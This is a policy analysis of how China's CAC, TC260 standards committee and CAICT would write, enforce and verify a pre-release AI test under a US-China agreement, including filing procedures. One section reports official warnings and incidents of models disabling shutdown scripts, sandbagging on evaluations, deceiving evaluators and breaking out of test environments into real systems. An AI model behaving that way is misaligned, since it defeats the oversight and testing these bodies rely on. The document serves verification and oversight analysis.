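# Chinese technical bodies that would implement and verify AI agreements

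## The bodies and the tasks an AI agreement would give them

China regulates artificial intelligence mainly through its internet regulator, which relies on standards committees and research institutes for much of the technical work. In 2026 the Chinese and US governments discussed AI at three meetings between their presidents. They agreed on a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. None of this yet limits what developers in either country may build, but a later agreement might, for instance by requiring a test of every frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day). Chinese bodies would then have to write the test, make companies take it and identify any that did not, and people outside China would want proof that this had been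 done.

### The regulator, the standards committee and the testing institute

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the internet regulator, and an agreement could not work without it because it can give companies orders. Under a second name, it is also the office of the Communist Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, so it answers to the top of the Party. The CAC writes binding rules, often jointly with other ministries, and can require a provider to correct or suspend a service. It also runs the country's filing (*bei'an*) systems, through which providers submit algorithms and generative AI services to it. A lighter local procedure, registration (*dengji*), covers applications that call a model already on file. According to Lee and Hedlin's October 2026 commentary, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, the CAC has recently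 demanded behavioural controls, traceable models, security tests and safeguards against loss of control, meaning a model that escapes human direction.

TC260 (the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity) writes China's cybersecurity and AI safety standards. It belongs to the national standards system and works under the CAC's guidance. It usually issues recommended standards, marked GB/T, which companies may lawfully ignore until a regulation or regulator makes compliance a condition of something they need, such as permission to launch. TC260 also publishes guidance that carries less weight than a standard, including the voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework of 2024. It has no power to punish companies that disregard its standards or guidance.

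The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) handles testing. It is a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), while a different ministry runs the filing systems. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey from late 2024, dates CAICT's third-party AI evaluations back to 2018. CAICT also manages an MIIT laboratory for AI evaluation and has a leading role in China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which brings together companies and universities. These roles give it considerable influence over the industry, but it has no power of its own to compel companies to take part in its evaluations. The survey suggests that they take part largely for commercial reasons, since a good score helps to sell a product. A developer that expects an embarrassing score therefore has an incentive to stay away.

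| Body | Answers to | Writes rules | Tests models | Can compel a company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAC | The Party's cyberspace commission and the State Council | Yes, binding ones | Checks services during filing, with outside technical help | Yes |
| TC260 | The national standards administration, under CAC guidance | Standards, mostly voluntary | No | No |
| CAICT | MIIT | Contributes to standards | Yes, largely on a voluntary basis | No |

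Several smaller organisations support the CAC. CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, handles network security incidents. The CAC's data and technology support centre provides it with technical services, and the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies is its policy research arm.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of existing institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, government bodies that Britain and the United States began setting up in late 2023 to study and test advanced models. The association has no regulatory powers, and it is uncertain how much testing it could do itself.

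Foreigners seeking a Chinese partner have tended to look for something that resembles an AI safety institute. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* systematically surveyed the candidates and shortlisted five: CAICT, TC260, two government-backed laboratories and an institute at Tsinghua University. It includes a chapter on the CAC but does not shortlist it. The shortlist is sensible for scientific exchange, but an agreement would need a body that could make developers comply, and the CAC is the only one that could.

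Lee and Hedlin identify the same gap in China, which they argue still has no specialised central body like the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre (CAISI, also called CAISSI in 2026 sources). The CAC, MIIT, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC, the economic planning agency), the science ministry and others share oversight, and some government agencies lack the technical skill to assess a frontier model. Many of the most experienced people work in private research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's best model, read its internal logs or order changes. CAICT belongs to the state but is hardly better able to do these things.

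The United States has roughly the reverse problem. It has a specialised testing centre, but Lee and Hedlin put the centre's funding at $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. No federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. China could fairly ask how the US government would know whether its own developers were complying with an agreement.

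### What the two governments have agreed

China and the United States held official talks on AI before the current round, as CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a programme by the Chinese state broadcaster, recounts. The two governments agreed to open a dialogue after their presidents met in San Francisco in 2023, and officials held the first session in Geneva on 14 May 2024. In Lima that November, the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026, during Donald Trump's visit to Beijing, the two sides again agreed to hold government talks on AI. *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026) reported that Bessent described the purpose at the time as a "protocol" on best practices that would keep non-state actors from getting hold of powerful models.

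The September 2026 summit in Washington produced the most important texts, which are very short. The Chinese text is point seven of an eight-point list in Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026). It says the two sides will set up an AI dialogue to discuss risks and benefits, hold the next round in November, and establish a communication channel for AI incidents. The American text, a White House fact sheet titled *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), has nearly the same content. Its AI passage, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), provides only for an exchange of views and a channel.

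ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' wordings, which have small but substantive differences. Washington's refers to "Super Intelligence (SI)" where Beijing's refers to "AI", and Washington's places the next exchange "by" November where Beijing's says "in" November. The Korea Times took the date to refer to the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen that month. People from TC260 or CAICT would have much to do at a working meeting of specialists, but not at a summit session.

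The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the new term. Beijing did not quite confirm this. Its foreign ministry said that it "attaches importance" to the American position and "respects" the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Each side can use its own word while they are only setting up talks, but a limit would be harder to write without a shared term. Most researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far beyond human ability, but the White House now uses it for all AI, so a limit would cover very different models depending on which meaning it used.

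The channel's purpose is still unclear. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither the threshold for using it nor the content of a notification was clear. Accounts also differ on whether the channel exists yet. Kevin Rudd, the global president of the Asia Society, told CCTV News in a programme that aired by 5 October that, as he understood it, the channel was already running. On 19 November, Veja still expected the two sides to settle the details in the following days (*O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*). Both accounts may be right, since officials can open a channel before they agree on what to send through it.

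The AI channel is also separate from the military one. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two governments would speed up work on military crisis communications, and Xinhua reported that the two armed forces want to sign a memorandum on this soon.

Pre-release testing entered the public record on 10 November, in remarks Bessent prepared for a New York audience. He expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest either government has come to discussing a testing agreement, but the remarks are still some way from that. Bessent was only describing what he expected from a coming meeting, and governments can share testing practices without disclosing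 any results.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said this applied to "any military decisions", then only to the launch of a "major military operation". The first version would cover an AI system that selects targets within an operation already under way, but the second might not.

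The Chinese account is more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which follows Xinhua, reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI safety risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control". UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*, a Taiwanese report that also draws on Xinhua, includes the same line and mentions neither a military undertaking nor model testing. Xi's statement is compatible with what Bessent described but does not confirm it. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is narrower and better supported, because the Chinese state broadcaster also reports that both presidents affirmed it.

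Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least some minimum limits on AI, but when the interviewer asked what the minimum was, he said they had not discussed definitions (Zhang [張], 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). At the regional summit in the same city, however, he said that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of the technology, according to Veja.

Li Yan (李豔), in *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*, suggests that the dialogue include a mechanism for risk warnings and incident notices, red lines for high-risk behaviour, and work on aligning standards. Li directs the technology and cybersecurity institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank, so Beijing is probably willing to hear the proposals, though they do not commit it to anything. Aligning standards would directly involve TC260.

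So far the technical bodies have had little visible part in the talks. UDN's list of the Chinese officials who sat with Xi in Shenzhen includes the finance and foreign ministers and the head of the NDRC, but not the head of the CAC or of MIIT. A list of summit attendees is weak evidence about who prepares the work, but it fits with Lee and Hedlin's report that the government has sent officials from both the CAC and the NDRC to Chinese laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models. The NDRC, China's planning agency, evidently has a say in this, and its main concern is economic growth.

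UDN also reports that the two sides will draw up an action plan to carry out the presidents' agreements. According to The Straits Times, Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Neither report mentions a new AI commitment as part of these plans.

The published wording on AI contains no verification clause. It gives neither government the right to inspect or see test results, nor a procedure for raising a suspected breach, and the officials' later statements do not mention such a clause. Lee and Hedlin expect binding and verifiable agreements to take a long time.

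### Carrying out a promise, checking it at home and proving it abroad

Suppose China promised to test every frontier model for cyberattack capability before release. The example is plausible. Bessent's aim in May was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and The Straits Times reported that after Shenzhen he complained of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. The test would be a dangerous-capability evaluation, which is meant to establish whether a model can do serious harm. The testers might give the model a practice network and record how far it breaks in.

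To implement the promise, TC260 would define the test, the CAC would make it a condition of release, and developers would run it on each new model and submit the score.

In domestic verification, the Chinese state checks whether the developer complied. An official would need to confirm that the reported score came from the model on sale and not a weaker early version, that the test took place before the launch, and that the developer did not train the model to do badly on it. The official can't confirm any of this from the score alone, and would need the company's records and the skill to understand them.

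Foreign verification means that another government gets evidence of China's compliance that it has reason to trust. If the CAC tells the US government that all of the year's frontier models went through the test, the US government can believe the statement only as far as it trusts the CAC. Domestic verification could therefore work perfectly without giving the US government the evidence it needs.

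Conversely, American testers could measure a Chinese model's cyberattack capability without learning whether anyone in China had kept the promise to test it before release. Many Chinese developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so the testers would not need to ask anybody in Beijing. Even an alarming result would not prove a breach, because a country that has promised only to test may test a dangerous model and release it anyway.

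Domestic verification also assumes that the state wants to catch the offender. It usually will if a private company breaks the rules, but it may not if the model belongs to a state laboratory or if the government has decided that falling behind is worse than breaking the agreement. A foreign government would worry most about these last two cases, where a report from the Chinese regulator would also be least informative.

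The Chinese side would also distrust the American side. The obvious American recipient of Chinese test evidence is CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department. That department tightened China's access to advanced chips again on 16 November, three days before the presidents met. Chinese officials could reasonably fear that evidence they handed over to prove compliance would help the department design its next restriction.

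### The tasks in order

The promise to test for cyberattack capability breaks down into six tasks.

1. **Writing the test.** TC260 would have to turn "cyberattack capability" into a set of exercises, a scoring method and a level that counts as dangerous. Someone would also have to define "frontier model" and "release". If release means an offer to the public, a model that a company or the army uses only internally never has to take the test.

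2. **Filing the model.** The state cannot check a model it has not heard of. The CAC's filing systems already tell it which public services exist and who answers for them, and it would be natural to attach the new test to that procedure.

3. **Testing for danger.** CAICT, another evaluator or the developer itself would run the exercises. Lee and Hedlin would have technical bodies develop and validate such evaluations while the CAC sets the safety expectations. They also warn that evaluators, companies and agencies are all short of computing power for the work.

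4. **Inspecting the developer.** Somebody has to compare what the company submitted with what it did. This takes the legal authority of the CAC and the skills of a testing institute in the same room, and at present they sit in different organisations.

5. **Reporting incidents.** Some failures will show only after a model is in use. One of OpenAI's agents entered an Australian government health-data portal in June 2026, and the company apologised publicly on 28 September, according to CCTV News. China would need rules that bring a comparable event at a Chinese company to the government quickly, and a decision about which events go on to Washington.

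6. **Showing the evidence to the other side.** No Chinese body has an obvious claim to this job. The CAC would hold most of the records, while the foreign ministry conducts the diplomacy. Lee and Hedlin leave technology-transfer and export rules with the Ministry of Commerce, which would probably want a say before test data, or access to a model, went to a foreign government.

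## Writing the standard: TC260

A joint statement by two governments might describe a safety test in a sentence or two. TC260 would have to expand that into instructions a laboratory could follow, including which tools the model gets and for how long. China publishes its national standards, so foreign governments could read the instructions.

### From proposal to publication

A Chinese national standard begins as a project proposal. In AI safety, a company, institute or regulator takes the proposal to one of TC260's working groups, whose members discuss it. The Standardization Administration of China (SAC), the national standards authority, then decides whether to add the project to its plan. A drafting group writes the text, puts it out for public comment, revises it and submits it to expert review. The standard is then approved and published.

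SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026), a report from a European-funded project that follows Chinese standards, describes a recent case involving AI companions, which are chatbots that imitate a human personality. The CAC released draft rules for these services in December 2025, and TC260's AI working group discussed a matching mandatory standard at a meeting held between 31 March and 3 April 2026. The CAC issued the final rules in April, so the drafters had to revise the standard to fit them. The group's leaders expected approval in April 2027.

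Approval would come about a year after the working group's discussion and sixteen months after the CAC's first draft of the rules, though the approval date is a forecast. Companies usually get some time to adapt after publication. If the two governments agreed on a cyberattack test in January 2027, the same pace would produce an approved Chinese standard in about May 2028. Developers would probably have released several generations of models by then, and the test exercises might already be too easy.

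During the public comment stage, Chinese companies could object that the exercises cost too much or that the danger level is too low. With an ordinary domestic standard, the drafters would normally accept some of these objections. But if Beijing had already agreed on the danger level with Washington, TC260 could not change it without reopening the agreement. The negotiators would therefore have to decide which parts of the test the drafters may still change.

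A second mandatory standard, on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by using software and other tools), has reached a later stage. The CAC proposed it, and the working group took it up at the same spring meeting. Xinhua reported in late July that SAC had issued the project plan, less than four months after that meeting, under the number 20263116-Q-252 (the Q marks a mandatory standard). China Mobile, the state-owned telecoms company, leads the drafting with the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) and CNCERT, the computer emergency team.

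According to SESEC, the agent standard would require logs, a means of emergency shutdown, and human intervention in high-risk operations. The logs would help anyone who later had to establish what an agent had done. However, Xinhua describes the standard as covering agent products and services for the public, so it probably would not apply to a developer's internal agents.

Some participants objected to making the agent standard mandatory, arguing that the technology was immature and that nobody had clearly defined an "intelligent agent". Drafters of an international test could expect the same argument about the term "frontier model".

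Foreign observers could detect some failures at this stage without access to a laboratory. The promised project might never enter SAC's plan, might enter it as a voluntary standard, or might stay in drafting for years. Observers could also compare the consultation draft with the final text to see whether the drafters had weakened the test. The cyberattack tasks themselves would be harder to judge. TC260 could hardly publish a full set, since developers could train their models on the answers and attackers could learn from the tasks. It would probably publish the method and keep the tasks secret, so foreign governments would have to take their difficulty on trust.

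### How a voluntary text becomes a requirement

TC260 produces or contributes to several kinds of document, which differ in legal force.

| Document | Force in law | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | Companies must comply | Labelling of AI-generated content |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | Voluntary | Security requirements for generative AI services |
| National guiding technical document (GB/Z) | Voluntary, often for technology that is still changing | Connections between AI agents |
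| TC260 technical document | None of its own | AI Safety Governance Framework |
| TC260 practice guide | None of its own | Responding to AI emergencies |

A regulator can attach consequences to any of these documents, whatever its label. The clearest example is the security standard for generative AI, which is only recommended. The CAC relies on it when providers file a public service, and a provider that fails its test is unlikely to be able to launch legally. Tech Jacks Solutions' *TC260 National AI Standards*, a guide by an American company that sells compliance help, covers four generative AI standards that took effect in 2025. Only the labelling standard is mandatory, yet the guide lists pass marks that a customer's service "must meet". The company benefits if customers see the standards as binding, but its reading of the market is probably right.

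A practice guide can acquire the same force more quickly. In November 2025 the CAC proposed a cybersecurity label for internet-connected products, starting with home cameras. SESEC reports that by March 2026 TC260's secretariat had issued a draft practice guide with security requirements for the cameras. The guide serves as the basis for testing them. Within weeks a TC260 working group heard a proposal to write a national standard on the same subject. So the regulator had draft requirements to test against about four months after it proposed the label, and did not have to wait for the national standard.

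An agreed AI test could take this route, with a practice guide first and a standard about a year later. This would allow a quick start, but TC260 can revise a practice guide more easily than a national standard. A foreign government would want to know about every revision, since a small change to the time limit or the tools could make a dangerous model look harmless.

TC260 already writes practice guides on AI. In September 2025 it issued one on classifying and responding to AI security incidents, although AI Safety in China, a specialist newsletter, notes that the guide does not explicitly address frontier risks. In July 2026 Chinese standard setters published a draft guide on how agents interact with one another and with outside tools, according to MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard*. Drafting of the mandatory agent standard was just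 beginning at the time.

SAC can also change a document's status. The guiding documents on connections between agents, GB/Z 185-2026, cover how agents identify themselves, describe their abilities, find one another and call tools. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) reports that SAC plans to make the identity-code standards mandatory once pilot organisations have tried them. Negotiators could likewise pilot a safety test before making it mandatory, because its scoring is bound to need adjustment at first. They would have to set a date for making the test mandatory, or the pilot could go on indefinitely.

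### Who writes the AI standards

The AI standards come from TC260's Working Group 9 (WG9), which the committee formally established at the spring 2026 meeting in Zhuhai. WG9's chair is Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a government-backed institute that builds models and studies their safety. SESEC counted 89 member organisations in April, including the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell and Siemens.

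The foreign members have some value for verification. Even without an agreement, Microsoft's Chinese staff can read early drafts, ask why a threshold has changed and hear Chinese developers argue about it. But they attend for a company that wants to sell in China, and have no duty to report to the US government. Working group members would also see only the text of a test, not how a developer such as DeepSeek scored on it.

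The group has worked quickly. At its first meeting it discussed eight project proposals for 2026 and five standards under development. Its second meeting, on 12 and 13 May in Shanghai, drew more than 350 people from over 200 organisations and covered 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). On 18 July the group met again at Zhou's laboratory. *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026), an article reposted on the Chinese news portal Sina, reported that AI safety standards in six fields would soon go out for public comment.

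Most of what is publicly known about this programme concerns the safe use of AI in particular products and sectors. The first of WG9's new proposals listed in SESEC's *Agenda of SACTC260 First Standards Week 2026* (2026) deals with large models in government, and the two mandatory projects cover companions and agents. As SESEC describes them, neither mandatory project includes a test of whether a model could break into a network or help someone make a weapon. The July meeting dealt with safety rules for several industries. WG9 could take on a dangerous-capability test, and its chair's laboratory has relevant expertise, but this would be a different kind of work for the group.

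The members also have interests in the outcome. China Mobile will have to comply with the agent standard it is drafting, and Zhou's laboratory would have to take any test that covered its models. Companies help write technical standards in most countries because they know the technology. But a foreign government that had agreed to a safety test would reasonably ask who chose the danger level and whether that person's employer had a model close to that level.

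### Three versions of the governance framework

TC260 sets out its general view of AI risk in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which it has revised every September since 2024. The first version, *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), divided the risks into those inherent in the technology and those arising from its use. It already included the risk that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from humans. It also recommended registering systems whose computing and reasoning capacities had reached "a certain threshold", but gave no figure.

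Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025 and was considerably more practical. It added a third category of risk, for wider effects on society such as job losses, and principles for grading risk. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists five grades, from low to extremely serious, based on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the new version also contained more than 30 measures for the stages of a system's life. One is that developers should be able to return to an earlier version of a model.

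Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026, about ten days before the Washington summit. The CAC guided the work, and 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists two CAC institutions, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the data and technology support centre, among the drafters. CNCERT had organised the drafting of version 2.0.

TC260 writes in the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. It adds that people should watch whether the speed and direction of progress escape human prediction and control. This is a strong statement for an official Chinese document, but it appears in a preface, and the passage does not tell developers how to measure self-improvement or when to stop.

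The section on model risks deals with behaviour that would undermine a test. TC260 warns that a model may obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, or hide what it can do. It cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and others that recognised an evaluation and deliberately performed worse. Some models also broke out of their test environment into real external systems to improve their scores. TC260 names no company in that passage, but the last description fits the intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

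Chinese models can pose the same problem. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*, which draws on Reuters, reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the limits of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a CAC official, had called for particular vigilance about models that get around such limits and go on to attack real systems.

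A dangerous-capability standard would have to address these warnings. Developers want a low score on a test for cyberattack ability, because a low score permits release, and a model that hides its ability would produce one. The standard would therefore have to specify how hard testers must try to draw the ability out, for example by giving the model better tools, repeated attempts or further training on the task. It would also have to specify how they isolate the test environment. TC260 evidently knows about both problems.

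TC260 also observes that outsiders struggle to audit the safety mechanisms of closed models, while users of open models can remove these mechanisms and the developer cannot repair every copy. For an agreement, this means that testing before release matters most for open-weight models, because problems found after the parameters are public cannot be fixed in every copy.

Version 3.0 keeps risk grading. Its opening principles name the same three criteria as version 2.0 (setting, level of intelligence and scale of use) without giving figures, and an appendix sets out principles for the grades. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을...*, a Korean commentary on the framework, there are still five grades, which national standards and then industry rules are supposed to put into practice. A measurable cut-off would most naturally appear in those later documents. After version 2.0, TC260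 invited experts to help draft a national standard on classifying and grading AI applications, which should show whether "level of intelligence" is defined numerically.

The framework's drafters want testing throughout the process rather than only at the end. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described this approach in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state broadcaster's report. Assessments would take place at successive stages, with extra tests in an emergency. They would combine the company's own assessment with third-party verification and spot checks by the regulator. In principle, this would include checks during training, which matter because a model can become dangerous before its public release. Li did not specify the stages, the scores or what would happen after a failure.

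Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology support centre, said in the same report that China still urgently needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safety guardrails. His centre helped to draft the framework, so his statement is good evidence that most of the checking it describes has yet to happen. The tests he listed are also more basic than a test for cyberattack ability.

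### Preparation for law, or advice

Specialists disagree about how much the framework matters. Some think it shows where binding rules are heading. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, suggested that version 2.0 could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. Geopolitechs likewise considered version 1.0 valuable mainly as preparation for more detailed rules.

The treatment of agents gives this view some support. In 2024, TC260 described AI escaping human control as a distant possibility. In May 2026, the CAC, the planning agency and MIIT issued a joint policy on agents that treats "operational loss of control" as a present security risk, according to Outlook India. By July, China was planning a mandatory agent standard, and its proposed requirements included emergency shutdown. The framework may not have caused any of this, since the same officials were watching the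 same technology, but it would have been a fairly good guide to their concerns.

Parts of version 3.0 also read like draft regulation. OhmyNews describes a regulatory sandbox, a scheme for testing new products under supervision, with entry criteria for each sector and conditions for exemption from liability. In a television interview reproduced by 华侨网 (2026), the presenter said the framework also lists prohibited ways of downloading and using open-source models. Only a regulator could grant an exemption from liability, so the drafters presumably expect one to use the text.

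The framework's legal status supports treating it as advice. 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) reports that Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, accepted in the same interview that version 3.0 is guidance rather than mandatory law, but added that regulators could still measure companies against it. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun presented it abroad as a set of recommendations (ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026)). On this basis, the framework creates no legal duty to test a model, whatever it recommends.

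TC260's past recommendations have also had mixed success. The CAC's filing systems still depend on whether a provider offers a service to the public, not on the capability threshold TC260 recommended in 2024. Geopolitechs argued in 2025 that the CAC had become more cautious about new binding law and was using TC260's annual updates to keep its influence. If that is right, the framework may partly be a substitute for regulation.

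The two views are compatible if one separates the framework's content from the power to enforce it. The subjects it covers do seem to end up in standards, and the CAC can make those standards a condition of launching a public service. But a standard cannot create a right to enter a company, question its staff or examine an unreleased model, which has to come from a law or regulation. Outlook India notes that China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, as the American developer Anthropic has advocated.

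The framework is useful for foreign verification mainly as a common vocabulary. American negotiators could point to TC260's own warning about models that deceive their evaluators and ask how the Chinese test addresses it. They would find other parts harder to accept, such as the listing of export controls that cut off chips and software as a safety risk inherent in AI. TC260 thus treats a central American policy as part of the problem that governance should solve.

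### Other bodies that write AI standards

TC260 has several rivals. SC42, an older committee, deals with AI standards generally and works with a national group that coordinates who writes which standard. By July 2025 the two had identified 280 standards for the national AI system, 83 national and 197 for particular sectors, according to SESEC's *SACSC42 2nd Standards Week 2025* (2026). The list includes standards on safety and governance. Yicai's *智能体互联网从概念走向落地，首套国家级标准体系出炉* (2026) reports that the market regulator and MIIT are leading a programme of 146 national AI standards, some on safety in finance, education and health care.

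MIIT is the most serious competitor because it has its own standards committee, MIIT/TC1, and its own testers. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, reports that this committee started a project on general security requirements for AI agents, which sounds much like the mandatory standard in TC260. CAICT has built a testbed that covers agents' security, performance and ability to work together. DoNews' *AI智能体标准立项，安全治理从模型走向接口协议* (2026), a reposted article and a weak source, reports that MIIT has also sought comments on plans for industry standards covering AI safety governance and the protocol that connects models to outside tools.

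The ministry's priorities differ from the CAC's only in degree. A guide to AI industry standards, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, takes "seizing the development opportunities in the AI industry" as its goal, while also calling for security. TC260's framework also puts the promotion of AI first among its aims. Still, a committee that answers to an industrial ministry would probably listen more closely when developers complain about the cost of a test.

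TC260 and MIIT's committee could write different tests for cyberattack ability. TC260 might give the model eight hours and a full set of hacking tools, while MIIT's committee might give it one hour and a basic set. The same model might then break into the practice network under the first test but not the second. If the agreement said only that developers must pass "the relevant national test", a company could choose the one that was easier to pass and truthfully report that it had complied. Chinese and foreign officials could both have trouble comparing the results.

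Such a split is less likely than it looks from the list of committees. CESI, which runs TC260's secretariat and helps draft the mandatory agent standard, is an institute under MIIT. According to Xinhua, China Mobile drew on earlier work in both TC260 and MIIT's committee when it prepared that standard. The CAC and MIIT also issued the May policy on agents together, so the ministries can evidently issue a joint text when the State Council or the Party wants them to. In the translation by appsecadventures (2026), a security blog, the policy supports mandatory standards in health care, transport, media and public safety.

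The more likely difficulty is that the CAC would want TC260's test for anything it attaches to filing, while CAICT, which might have to run that test, also has a central role in setting AI standards. An agreement could reduce confusion by naming a single Chinese document, by number and edition, and requiring notice before anyone replaced it.

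## Filing an algorithm or a model with the CAC

A company that launches a chatbot for the Chinese public usually has to file with the CAC twice. It first enters the algorithm in a registry that the CAC opened in 2022, a step that is mostly paperwork. It then files the service under a newer procedure, in which officials test the model before the public can use it. English-language writers often call both filings "registration", which is also the name of the lighter procedure for applications. An agreement on testing would almost certainly build on the newer filing, because the older registry involves little or no testing.

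### The algorithm registry

The registry began with rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that decides which posts a user sees or which driver gets an order. Under Article 24 of the rules, which took effect in March 2022, a provider must file if its service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", meaning roughly that it could change what many people think or bring them together to act. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a 2024 study by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, notes that the provider files within ten working days of starting the service. The CAC apparently meant the registry as a record of services already running, not a permit.

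In January 2023 a second set of rules extended the filing duty to "deep synthesis", meaning services that generate or alter text, images, sound or video. These rules also apply to companies that only supply the technology to other businesses. Baidu has filed its ERNIE model twice, as a service provider for its consumer app and website and as a technology supplier for the products it sells to enterprises.

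According to *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide from the Guangzhou city government, a company filing an algorithm first submits its own details and waits for approval. It then describes the algorithm and the product that uses it, and attaches a signed undertaking, an account of how it manages algorithm security, a self-assessment report and a text for publication.

The public sees only that last text. Sheehan and Du (2022) examined the first thirty entries, which the CAC released that August, in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment study. Most were a single page with six short answers. The social media platform Weibo explained that its "hot search" list adds together a topic's popularity in searches, discussion and sharing, then multiplies the sum by an "interaction rate coefficient". Sheehan and Du remark that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm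 could more or less have guessed this.

Screenshots in the registry's user manual show fields that the public never sees. A provider has to name each dataset it used to train the algorithm, give the source, and state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. It also uploads the security self-assessment as a PDF. Other pages have titles such as "Algorithm Risk and Prevention Mechanism", but the manual does not show the questions on them.

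Sheehan and Du found no sign that filing gave the state access to the code itself, as some observers had assumed. They also doubted that the CAC had the expertise to understand everything it received, and cited a report of a meeting at which ByteDance employees resorted to metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to officials. That was in the registry's first year, and the CAC has had time to learn since. Sheehan and Du thought the registry was valuable mainly because officials could use it to see what they did not know and as a framework for requesting more information.

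By April 2025 the algorithm registry held 3,739 generative tools from about 2,353 companies and was growing by 250 to 300 entries a month, according to Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry*. Under the newer procedure, the CAC completed 446 filings in all of 2025, or about 37 a month. The gap fits what Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise, that the algorithm filing is largely a formality, unlike the newer one.

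### One provider's route to a filing number

The newer procedure is based on the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which the CAC issued with six other government bodies and which took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in China, and exclude research and other uses that are not available to the public. Article 17 requires a provider whose service could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm under the 2022 rules.

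Regulators developed a separate filing for generative models in practice, although Article 17 does not describe one. A Chinese lawyer told Bit Wise that formal legislation might follow. The CAC could therefore probably add a cyberattack test without a new law, but it could also drop the test later without repealing anything.

A company in Guangzhou that has trained its own model and wants to launch a chatbot first asks the provincial cyberspace office for the filing form. The company then carries out its own assessment of the model, normally against TC260's security standard for generative AI. The Guangzhou guide asks for information on how the model works, its training data and how the company reviews content. The company also submits the assessment report, its user agreement and privacy policy, the rules it gave its data labellers, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.

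The company must also provide details of its programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model, and two kinds of test account, one with the company's extra content filter on and one with it off. If the chatbot refuses a dangerous request on the first account but answers it on the second, the tester knows that the refusal came from the filter rather than the model. This comparison would be just as useful in a test for cyberattack capability, especially with an open-weight model, which users can run without the filter.

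The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If it is dissatisfied, it tells the company what to fix, and the company changes the documents or adjusts the model and submits again. Once the province approves, the file goes to the national CAC, which reviews the documents again and does its own technical review. A company that fails at this stage has to start the filing over. One that passes gets a filing number, which the CAC publishes.

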